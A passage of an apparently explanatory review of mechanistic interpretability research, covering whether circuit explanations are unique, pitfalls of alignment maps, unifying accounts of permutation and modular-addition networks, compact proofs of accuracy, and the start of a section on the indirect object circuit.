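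Méloux and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of logic gates at once. The number of explanations for a network's behavior fell as the gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with many tasks has less capacity to spare for each. Language models perform many tasks, so counts from single-task networks may exaggerate how many explanations a language model admits.

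There is some evidence that larger networks also have more than one valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could therefore continue in at least 3,209 ways. In language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that both complete the gift sentences perfectly but hardly overlap.

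### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, and whether different neurons could produce the same change. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a whole language model, but a group of 12 neurons has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

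The main experiment used questions that take two steps to answer. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, the model must identify Simba and then recall Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each of three small models answered correctly by a sufficient margin. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with strong effects and replaced their activations with the ones they had on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer "flips" if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

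| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips with all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group of neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases but was never necessary. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone.

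These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the logits for the two answers. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results.

Arithmetic may explain much of the link, since the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons can flip the answer, so the 12 contain three non-overlapping sets that can each flip it. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. Separate subsets are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because they may just be different ways to add enough small contributions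 to the same total.

The 12 neurons were fairly specific to their question. They had nearly the same pattern of effects when Yavuz rephrased it. They typically shifted the margin by 150 to 190 per cent of its original size, but by only 9 to 18 per cent on other two-step questions. However, activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin by about 85 to 90 per cent, so some of the effect must come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

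A second experiment shows how a group of neurons can be mistaken for a shared circuit. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two capital cities in ten questions. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the two cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held on ten new questions. Yet the margin hardly changed when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. These activations were almost the same on every question, so they could have carried very little information about any particular country. The model relies on these neurons in all the questions, but there is no evidence that they help it find the right capital.

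These findings apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, at the last position in the prompt. A wider search might find separate subsets in the cases that seemed to have none. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets by their margins, without checking what the model would write. Neurons that can change an answer may not be the ones that normally produce it.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

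Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers who want to test an algorithm often can't assign each variable its own neurons. They instead learn an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two runs and convert back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

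Distributed alignment search, the standard method, adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. It normally restricts $\phi$ to rotations, which are linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm matches any network, given five assumptions:

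- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation vector identifies its input exactly. A complicated enough map $\phi$ can therefore act as a lookup table that supplies, for each swap, an activation that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The match is then perfect, but the researcher learns nothing about the network because $\phi$ itself carries out the algorithm.

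Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice by testing the gift sentences on Pythia, a family of small language models. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. When they used a neural network as $\phi$, the swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which still fail the task, though the match was worse than before training.

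Linear maps gave a more believable result than the powerful maps, which matched throughout training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps came close to a perfect match only when training was complete, and the match improved as the model's performance did.

The powerful maps did fail one test, giving a poor match when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a map that researchers fit to limited data may not work on new inputs. To guard against this when testing a shared-circuit explanation, researchers can fit the map on one task and keep it fixed for the others.

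### Restricting the maps

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They connect this to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object implements almost any computation if we can match physical states to computational states however we like. Many philosophers expected that requiring the match to respect causes and counterfactuals would solve the problem. The theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough, because interchange interventions test both and a flexible map still passes.

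Linear maps are the most popular restriction. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, either sameness or difference. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to sets of neurons, but rotating a layer's activations revealed it. It is also plausible that later layers can most easily use information that a linear map can extract.

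Researchers disagree about whether networks always store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that clearly don't, but in 2025 they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues thought there was already strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. If they are right, linear maps will miss some real mechanisms, while maps flexible enough to find them may also find mechanisms that don't exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers had the same unresolved argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself.

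Linear maps can produce false matches as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that distinguishes inputs and one that changes the output. For example, a model might record the gender of a sentence's subject along one direction and control whether the next verb is singular or plural along another. A map that combines them can make a swap from "man" to "woman" change "is" to "are", though the model doesn't normally connect gender to verb number. They trained such a map on a Pythia model, and the swaps had a strong effect.

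Their other case tests a hypothesis that a researcher might believe, that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map found a candidate, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But Sutter and colleagues found that, in the map's coordinates, the direction that distinguished sums that need a carry from sums that don't was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, a sign that the map had joined two unrelated directions. When they removed both, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model therefore seems able to add without the candidate variable, although backup components could have hidden some of the damage.

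The same error could make a shared circuit appear to exist where there is none. A map could link a direction that distinguishes inputs in one task to a direction that controls the output in another, and a single variable would then seem to control both tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

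### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers take the realist view that a network runs one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. The results above are a serious problem for this view. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realist claims require identifiability, meaning evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Preferring simpler explanations is unlikely to be enough. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. These criteria would exclude {A} in the two-pathway example, because B also affects the output.

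Requiring a unique explanation may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But this comparison covers only some of the conflicts between circuits, because experiments can resolve others. For example, setting A to 1 distinguishes {A} from {B}.

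Others hold that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control. Wu and colleagues gave a version of this answer when critics said their swaps might activate pathways that are normally dormant. On this view, many of the duplicates are harmless, but researchers still have to choose. For example, {A} and {B} both predict the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly, but someone who relied on {A} and deleted A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued. *Dead Salmons* has the same practical aim, but says researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer and then report every explanation that answers them equally well. Researchers who had only faithfulness scores should therefore report that either pathway suffices.

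A third proposal, from Vilas and others, is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests, as cognitive neuroscientists do. The addition example supports this, because the carrying variable passed the swap test but looked doubtful once Sutter and colleagues examined the map's geometry and tried ablation. But the number of tests matters less than whether an explanation can fail them for different reasons. Testing for both faithfulness and minimality, for example, still leaves both {A} and {B} as candidates.

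Researchers can decide between a shared circuit and separate fits without finding a unique circuit for each task. If every circuit that survives the tests for one task overlaps with every circuit that survives for another, the tasks share components whichever circuits are correct. If only some pairs overlap, finding one that does is weak evidence that the tasks share components. Researchers can't list all the surviving circuits in a language model, but they can repeat the search with different settings and see whether the overlap remains.

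## Small networks analysed in full: group operations and modular addition

Researchers can most easily work out what shared components compute in small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where they can list every input and inspect every weight. Even so, in the two cases below, different teams published different algorithms for nearly identical networks, and a later team proposed one account to cover the earlier ones.

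### Composing permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five items in a row, called permutations. Doing one permutation after another always has the same effect as a single permutation. The 120 permutations, combined in this way, form the symmetric group $S_5$. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must output $x \star y$, the result of doing $y$ first and then $x$. There are $120^2 = 14{,}400$ possible input pairs.

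The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron $i$ has three lists of 120 numbers: $l_i$ for the first input, $r_i$ for the second, and $u_i$ for the possible answers. The score for answer $z$ is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = \mathrm{bias}(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big],$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron can therefore only add a number for $x$ to a number for $y$ and cut the result off at zero. The puzzle is how 128 such neurons manage to compose permutations.

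*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier answers. One, from Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023), uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the permutations, and an irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, and Chughtai's group noticed that each neuron's lists are built from the matrix entries of only one. They proposed that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. But they treated the ReLU step as a black box, so they did not explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

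Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and saw a different pattern. The 24 permutations that move the item in place 1 to place 3 form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's number for an input is nearly constant within each block, and that its two numbers cancel when $x \star y$ belongs to a particular block, such as the permutations that move the item in place 1 to place 5. When the numbers don't cancel and the neuron is active, it raises the scores of answers outside that block, so on this account the network works by elimination. Wu and colleagues object that many lists of numbers would cancel in the right cases, but most would make a poor network because they could also cancel in the wrong ones. The account doesn't specify which lists the network uses, and it leaves out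 the bias.

### A circuit that implies both patterns

Wu and colleagues found that each circuit depends on a small set of vectors that the representation permutes. In the simplest case there are five vectors, one for each place in the row, and the circuit can be described without matrices.

Give each of the five places a number, $a_1$ to $a_5$. The circuit has one neuron for every pair of places $(j, i)$, which makes 25, and that neuron tests whether $x \star y$ moves place $j$ to place $i$. It computes

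$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a_{x^{-1}(i)} - a_{y(j)}\big],$$

where $y(j)$ is the place to which $y$ moves $j$, and $x^{-1}(i)$ is the place from which $x$ moves an item to $i$. If these are the same place, the combined permutation does move $j$ to $i$, the two numbers cancel, and the neuron stays inactive. If the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that moves $j$ to $i$, relative to the others.

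Suppose $y$ moves place 1 to place 3, and $x$ moves 3 to 5, 4 to 2 and 1 to 4. The correct answer then moves 1 to 5. Let $a_1 = 1$, $a_3 = 2$ and $a_4 = 5$.

- The neuron for "1 to 5" computes $2 - 2 = 0$ and penalises nothing.
- The neuron for "1 to 2" computes $5 - 2 = 3$ and penalises every answer that moves 1 to 2.
- The neuron for "1 to 4" computes $1 - 2 = -1$, which ReLU turns into zero, so this error goes unpunished here.

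The neurons don't lower the right answer's score, and if one neuron fails to penalise a wrong answer $z$, another does. For $z$, the five relevant neurons compare the same five numbers in two different orders, so the differences add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, at least one difference must be positive, which lowers the score of $z$.

Both earlier patterns follow from this. The number $a_{y(j)}$ depends only on where $y$ moves $j$, so it is constant on each block of 24 permutations, as Stander's group saw. It is also a combination of entries of the matrix representing $y$, as Chughtai's group saw. Wu and colleagues proved that a single list of numbers has their structure exactly when it shows both patterns, and that neither pattern implies the other.

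The new account also describes how the neurons fit together. The list for the answers is tied to the lists for the inputs, the same numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ recur in all 25 neurons, and every pair of places is included. Neither earlier account has these constraints, and the argument that wrong answers always lose points depends on them. Without them, the new account would only join the two old ones with "and", which Friedman would not have counted as unification. A trained network contains several circuits of this kind, for different representations, and adds up their scores.

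The account also answers a question that Chughtai's group had left open: why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional irreducible representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors for the common one has five members, while the smallest set for the rare one has ten. (The rare one also reverses every vector when the permutation is odd, so the set must include each vector's opposite.) A complete circuit has a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the common representation takes $5^2 = 25$ neurons and the rare one takes $10^2 = 100$. A network with 128 hidden neurons has room for five circuits for the common representation but only one for the rare one.

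| Representation | Dimensions | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 (a special shortcut) |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The order of the rows also matches how often networks learn these representations, from most to least. Dimension alone can't produce this order, since it would leave two ties and put the sign-standard representation ahead of both five-dimensional ones. The frequencies were already public when Wu and colleagues wrote, so the match was not a forecast. But group theory fixes the sizes of the sets, leaving nothing to adjust, so the match is hard to dismiss as a fit.

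### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the rival accounts with compact proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies and checked that the proofs also worked on 151 networks trained from different random starts.

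The aim is to guarantee that a network is right on at least some percentage of its inputs. Running it on every input always achieves this and requires no understanding of the network. Running it on half the inputs and finding no errors guarantees 50 per cent with half the work. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the exhaustive check takes about a minute for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, but for twenty numbers it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. By this measure, an explanation is good if it gives a better guarantee for the same work.

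For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network. The explanation supplies a label for each neuron, and a program uses the labels to write down the weights the network would have if the explanation were exactly true.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one. If the account of Wu and colleagues holds exactly, all 14,400 inputs are equivalent by symmetry, so running the idealised network on one input gives the margin for all of them.
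3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealised ones. With $\tilde f$ for the idealised scores, the relevant distance is
$$\max_{z \neq x\star y}\big|\tilde f(z) - f(z)\big| + \tilde f(x \star y) - f(x \star y).$$
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on those.

Suppose the idealised margin is 5. If the real scores for some input can reduce that margin by at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 2. If they can reduce it by up to 6, the network may well be right, but the proof can't count that input as correct.

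The program's bound holds whether or not the explanation is correct. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which lowers the bound, possibly to zero. Wu and colleagues found that one step in labelling the neurons was unreliable, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Choosing the best of several attempts would inflate an ordinary measure of fit, but it is safe here because the bound from every attempt is valid.

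The method also separates circuits from fitted correlations more sharply than a likelihood score does. A regression fitted to the network's outputs might predict them perfectly, but it gives no bound on the network's behaviour on untested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore note that a useful bound generally requires a causal-mechanistic explanation.

### One hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ from different random starts and calculated three guarantees for each.

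| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Account of Wu and colleagues, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The same, only the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

The average guarantee of 50.4 per cent is misleading because the guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a zero guarantee did not fit the account, either because the numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of places had no neuron. The networks in which the numbers varied also had larger weights and a higher error on their training measure, which suggests that training had got stuck in a poor solution.

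They looked for these defects after seeing which proofs had failed, so the 91.7 per cent figure is for a group chosen partly in hindsight. But the defects are visible in the weights, and the proofs had failed for these networks before anyone knew what was wrong with them. All 100 networks showed both the representation pattern and the coset pattern, so a researcher who checked only for those would have concluded that the same explanation covered every network.

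The coset account's bound of zero is weaker evidence against it than it looks. A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the proof clumsy. To compute a bound, researchers have to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they must assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves a detail open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly harsh. They did try to make the test fair, for instance by training extra networks without a bias because the coset account doesn't cover it, but the bound was still zero.

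At this size, with 120 permutations, the measured speedup was only threefold, although in theory the work falls by a factor proportional to the number of permutations. The account also fitted only 52 per cent of networks on $S_4$, the permutations of four items, and 22 per cent on $A_5$, the 60 even permutations of five items. The guarantees cover only whether the top answer is right. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the network's loss, which depends on its confidence as well, but got no useful result.

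### Interventions that would have supported either account

Stander and colleagues had already tested the coset account by intervention, and the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the same interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so it has no useful cosets and the account can't be true of these networks.

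| Change to the network | Accuracy, $S_5$ | Accuracy, addition with 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions had the same effects on both networks, as expected. In $S_5$ the order of the inputs matters, so swapping their weights should break any algorithm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made both networks more confident, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is half of $|x|$ plus half of $x$, and in the circuit of Wu and colleagues the $x$ term cancels out, so the change doubles the useful signal whether or not cosets are involved.

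These problems are specific to the interventions used, which altered the whole network at once. There was also no rival to the coset account that predicted different results. An interchange intervention on the neuron for "1 to 5" would have been a more demanding test.

### Clocks and pizzas

The second dispute is about what networks trained on modular addition do after arranging the numbers in a circle. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $7 + 8 = 3$. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies of this task regularly find the circular arrangement.

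A network usually uses several circles. On a circle of frequency $f$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi f a/n$, so the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ go round $f$ times. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer and concluded that it adds the two angles, which gives the position of the answer directly. This became known as the clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) then reported that a transformer whose attention is fixed and uniform does something else, which they called the pizza. It averages the two points:

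$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi f (a-b)}{n}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\pi f (a+b)/n)\\ \sin(\pi f (a+b)/n)\end{pmatrix}.$$

On a clock face with frequency 1, the clock circuit adds 3 and 5 by adding their angles, which gives the point at 8. The pizza circuit takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, 87 per cent of the way to the rim. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 8 lie on the line between 4 and 10 o'clock, so the disc divides into slices, and the slice containing the midpoint identifies the sum. The weakness is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. For 1 and 7, which also add up to 8, the midpoint is the centre of the disc, which belongs to every slice. A second circle with frequency 2 helps because 1 and 7 fall on the same point there, so their midpoint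 is on the rim.

Zhong's group also found networks that seemed to contain both circuits. This was a serious counterexample to the hope that networks trained on the same task reach the same solution.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces one large modular sum with several small ones.

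Let $n = 91 = 7 \times 13$, and add 40 and 61. Dividing by 7, the two numbers leave 5 and 5, which add up to 10, or 3 after removing another 7. Dividing by 13, they leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10. So the answer $c$ has to satisfy two conditions:

- $c$ leaves 3 when divided by 7, so it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and so on.
- $c$ leaves 10 when divided by 13, so it is one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

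Each list is a coset, and the two intersect only at 10. This is the correct answer, because $40 + 61 = 101$, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 91.

A network can do this with waves. Suppose it gives every candidate answer $k$ the score

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(k - a - b)\Big).$$

With $n = 91$, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers and a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13. The right answer, 10, is at a peak of both waves and scores 2. The number 3 is also at a peak of the first wave, but it scores only about 0.03 because it is near the bottom of the second. The next-highest score is 1.89, for 24, which is at a peak of the first wave and one step away from a peak of the second. The right answer therefore scores only 0.11 higher.

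Researchers often use a prime $n$, so no wave repeats exactly. McCracken and colleagues therefore relaxed the idea of a coset. With $n = 66$, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, and the numbers at its peaks form a true coset. With $n = 67$, the same wave has height 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. They call the numbers near its peaks an approximate coset. Each wave narrows down the answer only roughly, and the network combines several.

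How many does it need? They proved that if the frequencies are random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

This requires five frequencies when $n = 59$ and nine when $n = 10{,}000$ for a 90 per cent chance of a lead of at least a tenth of $m$. The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$. The exact theorem scales similarly, since $n$ has at most about $\log_2 n$ factors.

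McCracken and colleagues then trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's types of transformer, for many values of $n$. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with $n$. In the first layer, simple waves fitted the neurons well, and in many networks replacing the neurons with their fitted waves left accuracy at 100 per cent. The one large exception was networks with a single hidden layer and a separate input line for each number, which learn every available frequency (29 for $n = 59$). Adding a layer or a trainable table of input vectors sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

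### Does a loose enough description unify anything?

Any two algorithms fit the same description if it is vague enough. For example, "combines the inputs and picks the best answer" describes the clock and pizza algorithms as well as a lookup table. The approximate Chinese remainder account is much more specific, but parts of it can also be criticised as too vague.

The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. It allows any run of numbers a fixed step apart, of almost any length, up to all $n$ of them. The positive half of a wave is always such a run. McCracken and colleagues say in their appendix that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem, and they see this as a sign of a good definition. But it also means that once we know the neurons are waves, we learn nothing more from finding that they activate on approximate cosets. The clock and the pizza are both built out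 of waves, so both qualify automatically.

For later layers, the theorem allows linear combinations of approximate cosets. Any list of $n$ numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so this condition rules out very little. The experiments were stricter because they fitted later layers using only the frequencies found in the first layer.

The idea's history gives some further reason for caution. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever $n$ has suitable factors. Networks trained with $n = 66$ did favour frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that don't divide it. McCracken and colleagues developed the approximate version after this prediction failed. Revising a hypothesis is normal, but the approximate version is compatible with more results than the exact one.

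Neurons that were not waves could have refuted the account, as could a number of frequencies that grew in proportion to $n$. The account passed both tests in most architectures, but neither result favours it over its predecessors. A network that adds up the scores of several random clocks, or several random pizzas, would also need a number of frequencies that grows with $\log n$.

Wu and colleagues unify the two earlier patterns with a circuit that implies both and adds constraints of its own, which half of the networks violated. The approximate Chinese remainder account unifies the clock and the pizza in the opposite way, because each of them implies it. It is therefore a weaker claim than either, which makes it more likely to be true but also means it predicts less. McCracken and colleagues also extend their claim to permutation networks, because Stander's group had found cosets there.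 That step relies on the coset account, which gave a guarantee of zero on all 100 of the networks Wu and colleagues trained.

A later paper by largely the same team makes a claim that is easier to refute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice and that both types of transformer learn the pizza. Their reasoning starts from a neuron that adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same phase $\varphi$, then

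$$\cos(\theta_a + \varphi) + \cos(\theta_b + \varphi) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi,$$

where $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$. Every such neuron is a mixture of the same two quantities, and those are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons need four coordinates and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In neither case do they form the clock's circle.

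These shapes have different numbers of holes, which a computer can estimate from the activations. In two networks that Zhong's group had published, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza, the activations of a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency formed a disc, and two coordinates accounted for over 99 per cent of their variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of transformer were almost indistinguishable. A different architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side, learned the torus, so the method can detect a difference.

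This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the broader template, because a circle in the first layer would have contradicted it. It doesn't rule out the clock's formula entirely, since the earlier paper found waves in $a + b$ in the later layers of transformers. It also isn't an independent check. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that the torus and the disc are one solution, because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc, which makes the claim somewhat looser again.

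Such descriptions can also leave out differences between networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then used interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the answer at least 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. The networks may still share an algorithm, since the same algorithm can be implemented with different numbers of units.

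### Guarantees for larger networks

Compact proofs partly address the worry about abstraction, because a proof must allow for the worst case in every detail that a vague explanation leaves open. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues cite work by Chun Hei Yip and others, who showed that the neurons approximate an integral and used this to bound a network's error efficiently. Such methods are hard to apply to larger networks.

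Gross explained to Filan that noise is the main obstacle. Suppose 100 irrelevant terms each add or subtract 0.1. They usually almost cancel, leaving a total of about 1. But a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign and adding up to 10, unless that can be ruled out with little computation. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress such noise. As of March 2025, he had not seen anything that looked like a fundamental barrier.

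Another obstacle is that somebody has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features that covers all layers of a network at once. The proof treats the dictionary as the explanation and adds up its errors layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ is the error so far and layer $\ell$ can magnify differences by at most $K_\ell$, then

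$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \text{the new error in layer } \ell.$$

If every layer could double the error, ten layers could multiply an initial error by 1,024. In the experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single MLP block but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers reduced these interactions by penalising them while training the dictionary. When they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the dictionary retained 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. That should make proofs easier, but the penalty changes only the dictionary, so the model's own computation remains as complicated as before.

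Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result, a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar replacement for an MLP block, can depart from the model when words are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap was moderate in early layers and grew in later ones. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the bound on this gap by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. This is partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time. Their tools handle one layer at a time and can't yet follow an input through the full model.

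Other researchers guarantee something other than accuracy. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies which components belong in a circuit and leaves out those it can't certify. On the gift sentences, its circuits were as accurate as those from a standard method, with 58 per cent fewer connections. He and colleagues use statistics instead of proof. They state a claim in advance, such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer", and keep intervening on the network until the chance of wrongly asserting the claim falls below a chosen limit. They need more interventions when the network is harder to distinguish from the most similar one for which the claim is false. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims. The largest of these models is far bigger than any network for which researchers have a useful compact proof, but the claims are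 much weaker, since certifying that three heads carry the answer doesn't show how they compute it.

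## Interventions on a single task: does the circuit reproduce the model?

Nobody has a useful compact proof for a full pretrained language model, so researchers test circuits in these models by intervening on them. The usual test case is the gift sentences, a task called indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along one route but not along its others. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to the output with what it sent on a sentence about three unrelated people. For three late heads, this sharply reduced the margin between "Mary" and "John". These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues then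 patched the routes into these heads to see what directs their attention, and continued back towards the input.

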